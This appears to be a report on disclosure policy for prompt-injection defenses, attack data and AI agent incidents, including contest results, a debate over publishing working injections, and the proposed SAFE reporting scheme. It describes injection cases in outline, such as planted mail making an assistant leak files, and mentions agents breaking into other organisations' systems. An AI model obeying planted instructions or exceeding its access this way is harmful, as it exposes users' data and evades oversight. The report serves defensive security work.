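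| Detection rules | Other defenders, who can use and correct them | A list of wordings to avoid | Hours or days | Customers first, everyone else after a short delay |
| Fresh attack data | Makers of other detectors and models | Messages that work now | Nobody can recall it, and it stays dangerous until its targets resist it | Shared with affected makers and trusted testers |
| Incident reports | Companies with the same weakness | Hints about who is still exposed | Nobody can recall them, but makers can repair the weakness first | Confidential at first, public after the repair |

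Here, "detection rules" are rules that recognize an attack by its wording. A rule that limits actions, such as "send mail only to approved recipients", belongs with the enforcement code. The keys in secret-key defenses always stay private.

The default for weights depends on hosting, because withholding them from the public protects much less once customers have copies.

### Arrangements between open and closed

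Open enforcement code can work with a commercial detection feed. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, publishes an open source scanner and its methods for classifying jailbreaks, but keeps the dashboards of its threat feed behind a login. It also offers detection tools for other companies' products, with a guide to adding them to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models. LiteLLM's code is public, but its users have to trust 0DIN about which attacks the detector recognizes. If they stop using the feed, the gateway still works without its updates.

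Other vendors open their material after a delay. Snort's free users get most new rules after 30 days, while 0DIN holds back some reports for much longer. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so outsiders could read about 11% of them. 0DIN advertises that customers see reports "hundreds of days" early. A long delay gives the makers of affected models time to respond, but developers who can't pay get no warning in the meantime. The delay also keeps the reports from attackers only if 0DIN checks who its customers are.

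Vetted researchers can get access that the public doesn't have. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors using accounts that were exempt from bans. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gray Swan gave different groups different levels of access to the data from its contest to attack 13 models. The UK institute and its American counterpart received all the data. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested on a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, so they can learn how it performs without receiving the attacks.

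Confidential testing can produce public results, as it did in the same contest. Contestants saw only random names for the models, but the paper gives each model's real name and attack success rate, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer can use those figures to compare models under the contest's conditions. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating them as measures of security in real use, partly because contestants could see more of the agent's conversation than most attackers would.

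A private test stays useful longer than a public one because developers can't train their models on it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a collection of 4,700 attacks from an earlier contest, which its creators planned to keep as a private leaderboard and refresh through later contests. Regular refreshing is feasible, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

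Researchers can also publish their findings and withhold the operational detail. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models, and they describe it only in outline to prevent misuse. They released their testing software without the attack texts. They also released 95 attacks, about 1% of the 8,648 that succeeded, which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. This choice protects users of closed models better than companies that run Qwen themselves. The paper also prints a few short examples of other attacks.

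### Should researchers publish successful prompt injections?

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This temporary secrecy makes sense because it protects users until they can install the fix. A flaw in Docker's gateway went through this process in five weeks. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, which gives critical open source software a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Its backers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

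The security researcher Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that this process doesn't suit prompt injection, because nobody can fix it. A vendor that blocks one reported prompt creates an illusion of security, because another prompt often works the same day. Bargury sees a successful injection as a demonstration of the risk a vendor accepted when it gave an agent so much power. Customers need such demonstrations to decide how much risk to take. Bargury would still report mistakes in an agent's architecture to the vendor, but would treat individual prompts like malware, which researchers identify publicly as soon as they can.

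Disesdi Susanna Cox also starts from the view that nobody can patch these attacks, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a November 2025 essay quoted at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025), Cox objects to security testers posting libraries of prompts on the open internet. A system hardened against 50,000 prompts is still exposed to a nearly infinite number of variations, while an attacker can keep changing one published prompt until it works. Cox concludes that testers who publish the prompts they use endanger their clients.

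Daniel Miessler, who also works in AI security, replies that an incomplete defense can still be useful. Defenders who understand real attacks can add controls, and he considers even a 50% reduction in risk significant. He also thinks capable attackers already know how to combine and vary prompts automatically. He says careful testers share their techniques but not the exact prompts that worked against a client.

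Miessler compares published prompts to Metasploit, a public toolkit of attacks on known software flaws. He rejects a comparison with zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. Security professionals have long argued about publishing attack tools. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* reports that these tools helped newcomers learn and helped defenders understand their opponents, but also that state-backed attackers adopted one of them, Mimikatz, almost immediately after its release. Miessler says the evidence favors publication on balance, but his main support is an analysis by his own AI system, and its results were mixed.

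The contest offers some better evidence for Bargury's claim that another prompt soon works. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked. But the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the successful attacks may be small variations on one idea, and a defense that recognized the idea might stop many of them.

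Cox's concern also has some support, because an attack published against one product can work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had defeated Qwen worked on Opus. Publishing an attack on a strong model can therefore put many other companies' customers at risk. In *Claudini*, AI agents did much better when they started with a library of earlier attack methods, which is a reason to doubt Miessler's view that publication tells good attackers nothing new.

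Bargury's comparison with malware is less useful for deciding what to share. Researchers can publish a hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognize a malicious file without receiving it. A hash of a malicious prompt would match only an exact copy, so changing one word would defeat it, and publishing the full text gives it to attackers. Filigran's *PromptIntel* page describes software that imports malicious prompts from a community platform into a threat database. For each prompt, the software stores the raw text and an indicator that matches that text. This record is useful for investigating an attack or retraining a detector, but as a filter it would miss most rewordings.

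Private reporting can also fail when many products share a weakness. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that researchers often don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers. They propose a center that would pass standard reports to everyone concerned, along with legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. A narrower channel already exists for AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Progress Update* describes rules for exchanging jailbreaks and other attacks on members' models.

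Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by treating the weakness separately from the text of the attack. Suppose a researcher gets a mail assistant to send a confidential file to a stranger. The vendor can fix the permission that let the assistant write to any address, so the researcher should report the weakness privately and publish it after a reasonable deadline. No single fix will stop the exact wording from working everywhere, so the researcher should share it with affected makers but withhold it from the public while it still works on other products. Customers should be warned soon that planted text can make their assistant leak files, but the warning doesn't need to include that text.

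### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan for sharing reports of incidents that involve AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies now investigate most incidents internally, so others can't learn from them. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft, using NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model.

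Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents that members would have to report, including those in which an AI system gets into another organization's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks authorization. Members would also report some near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would have to keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions.

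The draft gives different groups different information at different times:

| Deadline | What members would do | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn affected organizations | Those organizations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | Those customers |
| Four business days | File an initial report | SAFE, in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate | Everyone |
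| 90 days | Report on repairs | Not specified in published summaries |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour deadline and adds that security, legal and investigative concerns could limit the 30-day report. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control. SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings based on them. These would be more useful to most defenders than the raw reports, and they need not identify the companies involved.

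A mail assistant that leaked files because of a planted instruction would seem to fall under SAFE's rule on confidential information. A planted message that the detector missed but the gateway stopped might count as a near miss. Many companies would prefer not to report either incident. Pilots who report promptly to NASA's system can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations, but SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection for admitting embarrassing facts. The alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information. SAFE would also collect many working attacks in one place, so a break-in there could do more damage than a leak from a single member.

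SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance lists it as the current request for comments, and no one seems to have announced that members have adopted it. The draft covers both open and proprietary systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not belong to the alliance. Their agents had already broken into other companies' systems when the proposal appeared.

### A company with a gateway and a detector

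Suppose a company has built two defenses for mail assistants and is deciding whether to publish each one. One is a gateway that runs on customers' machines and blocks mail to recipients the customer hasn't approved. The other is a detector that runs on the company's servers and looks for planted instructions.

The company can start with a rough estimate of exposure. It might assume that attackers find two working attacks a year on either product while it is closed, and six once it is public. Publication also brings in honest testers, so the company learns about each attack after 10 days instead of 60. The two products differ only in how long the company then needs to protect its customers, which is 5 days for the gateway and 90 for the detector. The yearly exposure is the number of attacks multiplied by the days each one remains usable.

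| Product | Exposure if closed | Exposure if public |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 2 × (60 + 5) = 130 days | 6 × (10 + 5) = 90 days |
| Detector | 2 × (60 + 90) = 300 days | 6 × (10 + 90) = 600 days |

With these invented numbers, publication reduces exposure whenever repairs take less than 15 days. The benefit of publishing the gateway depends on customers installing updates promptly. If they take another 30 days, exposure rises to 190 days if the gateway is closed and 270 if it is public. But attackers can decompile a gateway that runs on customers' machines, so they might find more than two attacks a year even if it is closed. If they found three, closed exposure would be 285 days and publication would again be better.

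The company therefore publishes the gateway's code and default policy, and sets up automatic updates. Each customer keeps its own list of approved recipients private. The choice between licenses such as Apache 2.0 and the Elastic License is then a commercial decision about competitors and makes no difference to attackers.

The company keeps the detector's weights on its servers, limits queries, and investigates accounts that seem to be searching for a way through. It publishes the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless messages blocked at several thresholds, so that customers can choose a setting. It also hires an outside team to attack the detector adaptively. The company agrees in advance that the team may publish the success rate and the number of queries, but not the messages that worked, because buyers would have little reason to trust a favorable result if the company could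 veto an unfavorable one.

A hospital might refuse to send its patients' mail to the company's servers. The company could let the hospital install the detector, but should then plan as if attackers will eventually get the weights. The hospital would need to rely more on the gateway, with a short list of approved recipients.

The company might later consider releasing detectors it no longer uses. An old version of the gateway gives other developers something to build on, but an old detector may also give attackers a private copy to practice on. The company can measure this risk by collecting 1,000 malicious messages that get past the old detector and testing them on the new one. If 600 also get past the new detector, the old weights are still too useful to attackers. If only 10 do, the risk is much smaller, although attackers could still use the old weights to look for other shared weaknesses.

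Now suppose a planted message gets past the detector, a bug in the gateway lets it add an attacker to the list of approved recipients, and the assistant sends the attacker a customer's contract. The company warns the customer at once, repairs the gateway, and publishes the bug with a list of affected versions so other users know to update. If it sells the gateway in the EU and attackers are exploiting the bug, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires it to warn the authorities. The company adds the message to the detector's training data and shares it privately with makers whose products may have the same weakness. Its public report can say that the detector missed a planted instruction without printing the message.
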